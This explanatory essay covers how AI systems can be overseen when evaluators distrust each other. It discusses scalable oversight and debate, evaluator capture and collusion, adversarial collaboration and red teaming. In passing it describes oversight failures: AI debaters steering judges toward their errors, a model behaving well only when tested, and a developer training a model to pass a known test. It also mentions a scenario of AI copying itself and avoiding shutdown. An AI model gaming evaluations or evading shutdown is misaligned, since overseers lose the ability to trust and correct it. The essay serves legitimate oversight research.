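# Overseeing AI when the evaluators do not trust each other

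## What goes wrong when evaluators distrust each other

Overseeing an AI system means examining the system or its output, reporting a judgement, and acting on that judgement by training the system further, releasing it, restricting it or holding it back. The evaluators are the people, organisations and AI systems that do the examining, and the judge is whoever makes the final decision after hearing them. Evaluators often have reasons to distrust each other. They hold very different views of how dangerous AI is, some work for the companies that build it, and many of the rest depend on those companies for access. Science, the courts, auditing and finance have long faced similar conditions, and AI researchers have borrowed from all of them. Candidate methods include experiments that opponents design together, separate teams for attack and defence, published reviews, prediction markets, payment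 rules meant to reward honest reports, debates between AI systems, voting rules, and rules about who appoints and pays the evaluators.

### Where human judgement comes in

Evaluation first comes in during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into a usable assistant, people compare several of the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those marks, then adjusts the first model until its answers score well with the second. An answer with a mistake that people don't notice therefore earns the same reward as a good answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) identifies the basic limit of such techniques as their dependence on a person's ability to tell whether an output is correct or valuable. Developers often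 hand part of the marking to another AI system, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a trade-off between human labels, which are expensive, and machine labels, which can be brittle. When an AI system does the marking, someone also has to decide whether it marks well.

For the gravest risks, the decision to release a finished model depends mostly on judgment rather than measurement, and careful people weigh the evidence differently. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method for finding out whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. The evaluation nonprofit METR reviewed part of a risk report that the AI developer Anthropic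 issued in August 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models was low, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The reviewers had read a private version of the report and a good deal of other internal data, so missing information probably doesn't explain why they differed from the company.

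### Scalable oversight and its single judge

Judging an AI system is harder still when it is better at the task than its evaluator. Scalable oversight means methods that let humans supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, who wanted to make limited human attention go further. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues had shifted the definition to focus on systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

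The British government's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, describes the idea these methods share as reducing a hard problem to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. In its example, a model writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. A second model might point out faults to them, or two strong models might argue opposite sides in front of them, a method called debate. *Comprehension Audits* reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading company using such a method in production.

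Most of these methods rely on one person to make the final judgement. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) observe in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that current protocols assume this person can judge each of the smaller questions clearly and correctly, although experts will still disagree about some of them.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) models two AI consultants and a judge who is less capable than at least one of them. If the consultants agree, the model assumes that the judge adopts their answer with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is very small. This is sensible if they reached the answer independently, but if they share a blind spot or have coordinated, the judge will almost certainly accept any error they agree on.

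The UK AISI post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* represents the human as a function H: X → ΔY, which takes a question from the set X and returns a probability distribution over the possible answers Y. The function may be wrong on a small share of questions, and nobody knows which. The post proposes letting one of the two debaters overwrite the human's answers on up to that share of questions, so that an argument wins only if it still holds after those changes. It concedes that skilled debaters may steer towards exactly the unusual questions that people get wrong, in which case a low error rate on ordinary questions is no protection. A more important problem for evaluators who distrust each other is that the function represents a single person. If two people answer differently because they want different things, their conflict can appear only as randomness in that imaginary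 person's answers.

The simplification is useful because, with one judge and a question whose answer the experimenter knows, anyone can measure whether a method improves accuracy. Most experiments on debate have done this. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), for example, relaxes the simplification for tasks too broad for any single expert. It asks specialists for weaker information, such as which answers they can rule out, and estimates an AI system's accuracy from their replies. This removes the assumption that one judge is competent at everything, but still assumes that judges mean well, because the estimate depends on the specialists' honesty.

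Evaluators' competence is also in doubt. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studies non-experts who see an untrusted model's output and may accept it too readily or favour whatever fits their existing beliefs. If a whole panel shares such a tendency, enlarging the panel won't cancel it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists reliable oversight under systematic human error as an open research problem.

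### Five evaluators and one release

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model, and five evaluators must decide whether to allow it. A security tester has spent three weeks trying to make the model break its rules. A statistician thinks the tester ran too few trials to conclude anything. A biologist has read the model's answers about pathogens and doubts that anyone else on the panel can follow them. An alignment researcher suspects that the model behaves well only when it is being tested. The fifth, a consultant, earns most of her income from the developer, and her contract is up for renewal.

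The tester, the biologist and the consultant vote to release, outvoting the statistician and the researcher. The two who lost can explain their defeat in several ways, and the right fix depends on the explanation.

**Different beliefs about facts.** The tester may be mistaken about how often the model misbehaves, so a confident verdict can be false. The natural remedy is to run more trials, preferably after the tester and the statistician have agreed what result would change their minds. This works when a feasible test bears on the dispute and both sides accept it, but those conditions can be hard to meet. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers on both sides remained quite uncertain how to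 put it together.

**Different values.** The biologist and the researcher might agree on every probability and still vote differently, because she worries about patients going without a useful tool while the panel hesitates, and he worries about irreversible harm. They disagree about how bad false approval (passing an unsafe system) is compared with false rejection (blocking a safe one). More trials do not resolve this disagreement, and may sharpen it by removing the factual doubts that let both avoid it. Paying evaluators for accuracy does not help either, because preferences cannot be scored against a correct answer. The panel needs a compromise, a voting rule, or an instruction from someone with the authority to decide how to weigh the two errors.

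**A private stake in the result.** The consultant may privately agree with the statistician but vote for release anyway because she has a stake in the result. Showing her more data would then achieve nothing. The usual remedies are to disclose the interest, remove it or remove her. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they examine and not depend on it financially or operationally. Independence is a matter of degree, though. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but AI companies supply the access and model usage that its work requires. Reputation can also be a stake, since an evaluator known for warnings has something to lose from a clean result. Removing the consultant would also leave the panel tied at two votes each, with its disputes over facts and values unresolved.

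**Capture or collusion.** Capture means that an evaluator has come to serve the interests of the party under examination. Collusion is secret coordination between participants who are supposed to act separately. After three weeks in the developer's offices, the tester may have come to see things as the developer does without being paid to, or the tester and the consultant may have agreed on their votes over dinner. In either case, the panel has fewer independent opinions than members, and a register of payments would not reveal the problem. Keeping evaluators apart until they have reported makes collusion harder, but it also prevents the statistician from talking the tester out of a mistake.

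In practice the four overlap. Cotra argues for bringing in outside scientists partly because they stand to suffer from a catastrophe but would gain much less than company staff from going faster, and she expects them to strike a different balance between safety and speed. Her argument is about both stakes and values. She mainly proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust them not to lie outright, but could check their judgement on the hard scientific questions, and evaluators would find it harder to hide favouritism. Publication therefore helps with incompetence and some kinds of favouritism, but it does much less against fabricated evidence and cannot settle how heavily a false rejection should count.

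### Four questions for any process

A process for distrustful evaluators tries to reach a sound decision without first making everyone trustworthy. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) argues that human institutions have long worked this way. They expect individuals to have limited attention and conflicting interests, so they rely on separated duties, hostile review and audits. Waites built a small version of such an institution from AI agents. One drafted documents, a second checked the drafts against the sources, and a third judged the argument without access to the sources. The checking agent classed 52% of the drafts it reviewed as containing fabrication. This result is suggestive at best, because the figure rests on the checker's own verdicts, every agent came from the same family of models, and there was no controlled comparison.

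Processes differ in who frames the question, who produces the evidence, who decides, and what happens if one participant lies.

These questions have fairly uncomfortable answers for the reviews of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic framed the question, since the report and the warning threshold were its own. It also produced most of the evidence and kept control of decisions about its models. The answer to the fourth question depended a good deal on the terms of each review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it entirely. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if the report had left out something important, they would have had little chance of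 noticing.

METR's assessment the following month was based on much wider access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. But METR had secured the right to say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so readers at least know that they cannot check the conclusion.

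### How much trust a process needs

The fourth question leads to a minimum trust condition, which is the least one must assume about the participants for the process to work. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sorted such conditions in an essay that HackerNoon reprinted as *Do trust models deserve their title*. He first asks how many participants must behave as expected, and out of how many. A neutral arbiter is "1 of 1" because the process depends on one particular person. An honest majority is "N/2 of N". One honest participant, whoever it is, is "1 of N", which Buterin considers much closer to needing no trust than to either of the others.

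*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) shows how someone can choose the more accurate of two AI models with help from two well-informed advisers, only one of whom is honest. The models might, for instance, predict how proteins interact, where checking even one prediction takes an expensive laboratory experiment. In the simplest version, the chooser draws random test cases and asks both advisers what each model predicts and what the correct answer is. She accepts their reports where they match. If they differ anywhere, she picks one point of difference and checks it herself. That check exposes the liar, and she relies on the other adviser for everything else.

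For any ε above zero, a more elaborate version almost always picks a model whose error is at most (1 + ε) times that of the better one, and it still needs only one check against the truth. This holds when answers are scored as right or wrong and all cases are equally likely; the guarantee is looser in general. With only one adviser, comparable precision would require checking nearly every possible case.

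That result depends on two conditions. The advisers must not tell the same lie, because the chooser investigates only where they differ. She must also be able to consult a ground truth at least once, meaning a correct answer known independently of what any evaluator says. The panel of five has no experiment that would reveal how the model will behave after a year of deployment. Canetti and colleagues do suggest that the method may not require honesty, since such protocols often seem to work when both advisers are self-interested and want opposite outcomes.

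The panel shows why an honest majority may not be enough. Four of its five members are honest, but they were evenly split, so the consultant's vote decided the matter.

Reaching agreement requires even more honest evaluators when some can lie to others in private. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) considers generals who surround a city and communicate only by messenger, with traitors among them. It proves that the loyal generals can be sure of reaching agreement if and only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. A panel of five that worked by private messages could therefore withstand one member who told different colleagues different things, but not two. Meeting in the same room prevents members from doing this, but the honest members may still agree on a wrong answer.

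Buterin also asks what motives the participants need, whether they must be unable to coordinate, and how badly the system fails if the assumption is false. He distinguishes failures that temporarily block something from failures that allow what the system was meant to prevent. For a release panel, these are roughly false rejection and false approval, and avoiding one can require much more trust than avoiding the other. If any of the five evaluators can veto a release, one honest and competent evaluator is enough to stop an unsafe model, but a safe model is approved only if none of them is mistaken, hostile or bribed by a competitor. A majority vote makes the risks of the two errors more equal.

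Relying on a neutral arbiter looks like the most fragile arrangement, because the evaluators have nobody to fall back on if the arbiter turns out to be partial. It is more workable when the arbiter's job is small. The statistician and the tester would probably never agree on someone to decide whether the model is safe, but they might well agree on someone to keep their sealed predictions and rule on whether an experiment followed the plan they had both signed.

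## Agreeing on the test in advance: adversarial collaboration

An arrangement with sealed predictions and a neutral referee might suit the statistician and the tester. Psychologists call a similar arrangement adversarial collaboration. Researchers whose findings contradict each other agree on what each possible result would mean, then design an experiment together instead of writing more rebuttals. The method suits disagreements about facts, but not about values.

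### The protocol

In the 1980s Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who both studied motivation at work, disagreed about whether people perform better when they help set their own goals. Erez's experiments had found a clear benefit and Latham's had found very little. Edwin Locke, a colleague of both, agreed to mediate, and the three described the outcome in *Resolving scientific disputes by the joint design of crucial experiments by the antagonists* (Latham, Erez and Locke, 1988). Their joint experiments showed that much of the difference in their results came from how they assigned goals. Erez simply told people what the goal was, whereas Latham also gave them reasons for it. Neither of them would probably have discovered this by running more experiments alone.

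Daniel Kahneman later helped turn the idea into a set of rules. He and Ralph Hertwig disagreed about a well-known error, in which people judge that a woman is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Hertwig expected the error to vanish if researchers asked about frequencies (how many women out of a hundred?) and removed an ambiguity in the word "and". Barbara Mellers arbitrated. *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports that asking about frequencies did not remove the error by itself, but that the error disappeared with Hertwig's clearer wordings once the experimenters removed unrelated filler items from the list. The paper includes both men's interpretations of the results, which still differed.

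It also suggests a protocol. With one step that later projects have put at the start, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Each side states the other's position until the other side accepts the summary as fair.
2. The two sides design a test together. If one of them doubts the other's earlier findings, the test includes a repeat of that work.
3. Each side records what it expects, which results would change its mind at least a little, and how it would explain a result it doesn't like. The arbiter keeps the record.
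4. The arbiter controls the data and rules on disputes about procedure. In some projects neutral researchers also run the whole experiment.
5. Each side may then propose one further study, because people who dislike a result tend to discover flaws in the test that produced it.
6. Everyone publishes together, whatever the result. Those who still disagree write separate discussions of a fixed length. If one side walks out, the arbiter may publish with the other and explain what happened.

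Adversarial collaboration works mainly because both sides record their predictions in advance. After a disappointing result, a researcher may honestly believe that she had doubts about the experiment all along, and a dated record of her prediction makes that belief harder to sustain. Both sides also commit to the test before either knows whom it will favour.

### What participants report

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked people who had tried the method whether it had changed anyone's mind. They contacted 87 participants in 18 projects, and 29 people from 13 projects replied. About 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and the researchers classed 41% as "complicated". A typical complicated answer was that the study had shown when each side's intuition held.

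No respondent thought the results had favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent had not changed their views enough. Isch and colleagues allow that the experiments may rarely have produced a clear winner, or that people may protect their theories even in an adversarial collaboration.

Most respondents found the work harder than an ordinary project, mainly because the two sides had to argue over every choice of method. None rated the result below their other research, and 27 would do it again, though nine of those would be selective about the circumstances. The three arbiters in the sample perhaps had the best view, because they could see which choices each team would have made without an opponent and how those choices would have led to confident, contradictory findings.

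These answers come only from people who had finished a collaboration or nearly finished one. The researchers did find one project whose members had given up on a joint paper, but nobody from it replied, and other failures probably left no public trace. The survey would look much the same even if half of all adversarial collaborations failed. People who suspect that their theory is weak also have good reason to decline the invitation, so they are probably underrepresented. And the respondents were describing their own open-mindedness and judging their own papers.

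So the survey gives a fair idea of what the method is like when it works, but almost no idea of how often it works. This gap is a problem for evaluators who distrust each other, because the projects missing from the survey are probably the ones most like their own.

### Two theories of consciousness

In a much larger project, supporters of two rival theories of consciousness fixed the criteria for success in detail. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness is a network's power to influence itself as a unified whole, and predicts that it occurs mainly towards the back of the brain.

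Scientists began planning a joint test in 2018. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out predictions that leading proponents of both theories had endorsed. The scientists publicly registered these predictions and the results that would count as a pass or a failure. Teams committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data.

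*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reported the results. The experimenters showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging in 120 people, with magnetic sensors outside the head in 102, and with electrodes inside the skulls of 34 epilepsy patients. For the first two methods, they tuned the analysis on a third of the usable data and kept the rest for the real test.

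| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what a person sees? | Best at the back; the front adds nothing | The front must carry it too | Both areas revealed the category of a picture. The back also revealed which way a face was turned, but the front did so only weakly, with one of the three methods |
| What happens while the picture stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | A burst at the front when the picture appears and another when it vanishes | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration. Many at the front responded to the start, but none of 655 showed both bursts as predicted |
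| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout the experience | The front and specialised visual areas, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory. A second measure, which the team tried afterwards, fitted the workspace theory better |

Each theory failed an important prediction. The worst result for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the brain, and the worst for the workspace theory was the missing second burst. Weak instruments are unlikely to explain the missing burst, because many electrodes at the front responded strongly when the picture appeared, and electrodes in visual areas detected responses when it vanished.

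Neither camp gave up its theory. In a statement published alongside the paper, the proponents of integrated information theory counted two of their three predictions as confirmed. They attributed the failure of the third to sparse coverage (only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas, against 472 at the front of the brain) and suggested that they might have named the wrong frequency range. They also objected that the analysts had not followed the registered rule for choosing which recordings to include.

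The workspace theory's defenders replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*. They counted several predictions as confirmed. They also pointed out that everyone in the experiment could see the pictures clearly, so the experiment could not test their central claim, which is about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. The original protocol included a second experiment in which people would miss some of the pictures, but the *Nature* paper covers only the first.

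Some of these objections may well be right. But the two camps could have argued beforehand about the electrode coverage, the frequency range and the visibility of the pictures, and the protocol exists to make them do so. Registering an interpretation in advance didn't stop anyone from finding a new one later, but it let outsiders see that the interpretation was new.

Ferrante and colleagues did not name a winning theory and left readers to weigh the evidence. They had also foreseen the main way a theorist could protect a theory from a bad result, which is to revise its anatomical claims and keep its mathematical core. This is possible because the cores are hard to test, so the experiment tested where and when each theory predicts brain activity.

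This was one of the critics' main complaints. Zimmer (2025), reporting for *The New York Times*, describes an open letter in which 124 experts called integrated information theory pseudoscience and argued that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) argues that several theories of consciousness share the predictions at issue, so a failed prediction counts against all of them rather than one in particular.

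Requiring both sides to accept the test causes part of the trouble. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a study from another adversarial collaboration, warns that searching for an experiment on which every theory makes a prediction can push researchers towards peripheral questions. I expect AI evaluators to face the same pressure.

Suppose a developer and a critic disagree about whether a model would deceive the people who run it. They might easily agree to test whether it can write malicious code instead, because tests for that already exist.

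The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Zimmer that the most to hope for from a successful adversarial collaboration is that other people change their minds. That could be enough for overseeing AI. The evaluators don't have to persuade each other, as long as the judge who decides on a release has a result that neither side chose after the fact and a record of what each side said it would mean.

### What a crux is worth

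A crux is a disputed point that would change at least one side's view if it were settled. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for cruxes in one of the field's widest disagreements, over whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as human extinction, or a collapse of population or the economy that lasts at least a million years.

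The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project over eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who were worried about AI. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, summarised that person's views and looked for cruxes. Organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas, tried out 33 of them in ten-minute forecasts and examined four in depth.

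The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussions contributed little to even this small convergence. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited government and public responses to AI, which were changing quickly that spring. Neither misunderstanding nor the strict definition of catastrophe seems to explain the gap. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, and when the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 32% and 1%.

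The project also measured how much each crux was worth. Take a forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe, U, at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that some question C will turn out "yes" by 2030, and that a yes would lower her estimate to 6.2%. Her estimate after a no then follows, because the two possibilities have to average out to what she believes now:

P(U | no) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U | yes)) / (1 − P(C)) = (0.25 − 0.2 × 0.062) / 0.8 = 0.297

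A yes would therefore lower her estimate by 18.8 percentage points, and a no would raise it by 4.7. The average change, weighted by the probability of each answer, is about 7.5 points. Rosenberg and colleagues call the expected change in a person's belief the value of information. They compare it with the maximum possible, which is the value of an oracle that told her whether the catastrophe will happen. Measured by entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory, this crux would remove about 5% as much uncertainty as the oracle. At least half the participants in each camp had a question with 5–10% of the oracle's value or more.

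A question can be informative to both sides without being expected to bring them closer together. Suppose a sceptic who starts at 1% also gives this question a 20% chance of a yes, and would move to 3.37% after a yes and 0.41% after a no. The two people would be 2.8 points apart after a yes and 29.3 points apart after a no. The expected gap is 0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3, or 24 points, the same as at the start. The expected gap never changes when both people agree on the odds of a yes and the same person stays more worried whatever the answer. To narrow it, a crux generally has to be a question to which they expect different answers.

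The project therefore used a second measure, the value of discrimination, which tracks the expected change in the gap. The best crux on this measure was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would alarm the sceptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations, while years without one would reassure the concerned group. Even so, the crux is expected to narrow the median pair's gap by only about 5%, from 22.7 points to 21.48. The Forecasting Research Institute says this is partly to be expected, since people who knew of a question that could settle most of their dispute would already disagree less.

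Most of the disagreement was about the more distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% to a group of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, close to the concerned group's 40%. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from what had happened to other species when more intelligent ones arrived. Knowing where the two groups disagree is useful, but no test that anyone could finish before a model's release will settle the disagreement.

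Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published a version of the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*.

Most of the project's questions will not resolve until 2030, so it is too early to say which camp forecast better. The institute's larger 2022 tournament, where it found the sceptics, has produced some early results. Superforecasters there expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters gave only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that then occurred. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters were further off on the Olympiad.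 The two camps would probably dispute how far these results should shift anyone's view of the year 2100.

### Opponents who expect the same evidence

Two other rival groups ran into a similar problem in 2025. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from one group, predicts that AI will probably transform the world within about a decade. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Members of both groups met at a two-day workshop that July to look for strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none.

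They published what they had in common instead. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists eleven points of agreement, including that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human values, that independent auditors should regularly examine the most advanced systems, and that rapidly improving AI in secret would be dangerous. The list is useful to a government that doesn't know which group to believe, because some policies make sense whichever group is right.

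The collaboration made less progress in settling the dispute. Both groups thought that AI systems would probably soon match human experts on most existing benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this would not show that AI can do the corresponding jobs, while *AI 2027* treats some of the benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating its own development. These benchmarks can't settle the dispute, because the two groups disagree about what the results would mean. They said that they were working together on measures that would distinguish in advance between the two futures they describe.

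Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, has also discussed why a middle ground is hard to find and how difficult it is to understand one worldview while committed to another. Restating an opponent's case is meant to help with this, and people have tried it on its own. Boeree's *Anti-debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy* describes an event where two opponents on AI regulation first argued in the ordinary way, then had to make the best case for each other's views and criticise their own. This may well produce better arguments, but it doesn't produce anything an arbiter can check.

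### How much good faith the method needs

Most of the evidence for adversarial collaboration comes from people who were willing to cooperate, although the method is often recommended for bitter disputes. Participants in Isch and colleagues' survey advised choosing opponents who are respectful and open to learning. The AI-risk project recruited people partly for being collaborative, and its moderators stepped in when exchanges became combative. Nobody has shown that the method works between parties who expect each other to cheat.

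The simplest option for a dishonest participant is to stall, since most decisions need everyone's consent. In *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, 't Hart and colleagues, 2026), two laboratories and the leaders of three rival theories must agree on any amendment to the experiment. This prevents quiet changes but gives each of them a veto. A dishonest participant can also hold out for a test that cannot hurt her position, or exaggerate how much some result would change her mind. She risks nothing by exaggerating, which is one argument for having people bet on outcomes instead.

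The arbiter is another weak point, and the choice of funder can also matter. Open Philanthropy paid for the AI-risk project, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants and some of the sceptics' background reading. There is no sign that this distorted the results, but a sceptic could have objected.

The protocol protects best against bias that enters once the results are known, because neither side can then choose the analysis that suits it or quietly forget what it predicted. If neutral teams collect the data, neither side has to trust the other's measurements. The method therefore seems to suit people who distrust each other's judgement much better than people who distrust each other's honesty. An outside authority could help by making participation a condition of release, so that a developer who stalled would not get approval.

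Time is a more practical obstacle. The consciousness project took seven years from first plans to publication in *Nature*. Abbatecola and colleagues' project began with workshops in late 2020, and they were still collecting data when they wrote the protocol that appeared in January 2026. The AI-risk project took only eight weeks, but the median sceptic put in 80 hours, and it ran no experiments. A panel with a release decision due next month can't do any of this from scratch, so it would have to agree on a test for a whole class of models before the next one arrives. AI might speed up the work. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, have used it to help with a dispute in psychology, and other researchers propose that AI systems settle their own disagreements by searching for cruxes.

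### An agreed test for a release

The statistician on the panel of five thought that the tester had run too few trials. The statistician and the tester could agree on how many are needed before running any more. Suppose they worry that the model will help with some forbidden request, and agree that a failure rate of one in a thousand would be too high. They might approve the model only if it never fails in 3,000 independent trials. A model with that failure rate would still be approved about 5% of the time.

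The same rule would also block many acceptable models. A model that fails once in 10,000 trials on average has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000. The panel could allow one or two failures, but it would then need more trials to keep the risk of false approval the same. How to weigh that risk against the risk of rejecting an acceptable model is a value judgment, and both evaluators should see these figures before they sign.

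The rest of the agreement would cover what people argue about afterwards. It would name the exact version of the model and its safeguards, since a later update could make the result worthless. It would also say how much time and access the tester gets, who scores ambiguous answers, and what happens if the result is inconclusive. Each evaluator would record a prediction and say which results would change their vote. The arbiter would hold the data and could publish without the developer's permission, a right METR's reviewers did not have when they examined Anthropic's account of misalignment risk. Agreeing on a measure beforehand might also have helped when METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the company's models had crossed its warning threshold.

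A developer that knows the test can train its model to pass, a problem that hardly arises in psychology because a brain can't prepare for the experiment. The two sides would have to agree openly on the procedure and the scoring, and leave the arbiter to keep the test questions secret until the day of the test.

Even that would not satisfy the alignment researcher, who suspects that the model behaves well only when tested. If he is right, 3,000 clean trials show very little. He and the developer would first need to agree on what counts as evidence that the model cannot tell a test from ordinary use, and they might not agree. In that case he should state on the record, before the trials begin, that a clean result will not change his vote.

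## Separate teams for attack and defence

The alignment researcher on the panel of five would not accept a clean result from a test that the model might recognise as a test. The panel could use his suspicion by asking him to attack the model and giving him access, time and a reward for showing that it misbehaves. The developer's engineers would defend it, and a referee acceptable to both sides would enforce the rules. The attackers and defenders could then be partisan, as long as the referee was fair and could check whether an attack had worked.

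### Who may do what

The team names come from military exercises and computer security. The attackers are the red team, the defenders are the blue team, and the referees are the white team. *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a red team as a group with permission to imitate a real adversary. The blue team must defend against it over a significant period and in realistic conditions.

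The white team's work begins before the attack. The team helps set the rules of engagement and the measures of success, according to NIST's *White Team*. For an AI model, the rules would fix the version, the time limit and the scoring of doubtful answers, like the agreement between the statistician and the tester. They would also specify whether the red team gets only the chat window that customers use or can also see the model's internal workings and training records.

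During the exercise, the red team looks for a way to make the system fail and records the attack so that someone else can repeat it. How much the blue team knows beforehand depends on the exercise's purpose. If its members know the date and the likely methods, the exercise tests their best defence. In an unannounced exercise, only a few people on the white team know the attack is a drill, so the exercise tests how alert the defenders normally are. The white team answers questions, settles disputes and stops the exercise if it threatens real operations. Afterwards, the white team scores both sides and reports the lessons.

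A blue team that earns points only for stopping attacks can win by blocking everything, so it should also lose points for blocking harmless requests. If the red team earns the same score for every successful attack, it will collect many trivial ones, so the white team has to weight successes by severity.

The colours in "red team" and "blue team" probably go back to the Prussian army. The CyberWire's *Red team blue team operations* traces them to a tabletop war game from the 1820s in which blue pieces stood for the Prussians, who wore blue, and red pieces for the enemy. Between 1923 and 1935, the US Naval War College ran war games that showed how aircraft carriers might fight independently of battleships, and the results influenced what the navy bought. WTOP's *Red teaming* (2026) credits the US military with popularising designated enemy teams during the Cold War. Intelligence work has a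 version without an attack, in which a second group reinterprets the same evidence. A commission under Donald Rumsfeld did this in 1998 and reached different conclusions from the intelligence agencies about the ballistic missile threat. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by advisers to the US defense secretary, recommended more red teams but called the Defense Department's record with them "mixed at best".

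### Why two partisans can be better than one neutral investigator

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, gave an economic argument for hiring two biased investigators rather than one fair investigator to do both jobs. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate it compactly.

Suppose a model is in a limited trial, and the judge can withdraw it, release it widely or let the trial continue. A strong reason to withdraw it and a strong reason to release it each exist with probability α, independently of each other. Looking for one of these reasons takes an investigator effort K, and if the reason exists, she finds proof of it with probability q. Each search therefore succeeds with probability x = αq. The judge follows the proof if it turns up on only one side, and lets the trial continue if it turns up on both sides or neither.

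The judge cannot see how hard anyone has worked. She can see the evidence, but she can't write an enforceable contract that ties pay to it, so pay can depend only on her decision. Paying the investigator when the trial continues would reward doing nothing. She therefore promises a single investigator a bonus, w, if the evidence leads her to withdraw or release the model.

An investigator who searches on both sides changes the decision with probability 2x(1 − x), and one who searches on only one side changes it with probability x. To make the second search worth the effort, the bonus must satisfy

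2x(1 − x)w − 2K ≥ xw − K, or w ≥ K / (x(1 − 2x)).

An investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides does not change the decision, because the two findings cancel out, and so earns the same as one who did not search. The required bonus grows without limit as x approaches one half, and above that point no bonus works.

Now suppose the judge hires two advocates and pays each a bonus only if she rules in that advocate's favour. An advocate who doesn't search earns nothing, while one who does wins with probability x(1 − x), so a bonus of K / (x(1 − x)) is enough to motivate the search.

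If each search costs £10,000 and succeeds 30% of the time, the single investigator needs a bonus of about £83,300. The judge pays it 42% of the time, so she pays £35,000 on average for £20,000 of work. The two advocates need bonuses of about £47,600 each, and each collects one 21% of the time, so the judge pays £20,000 on average, which is what the work costs.

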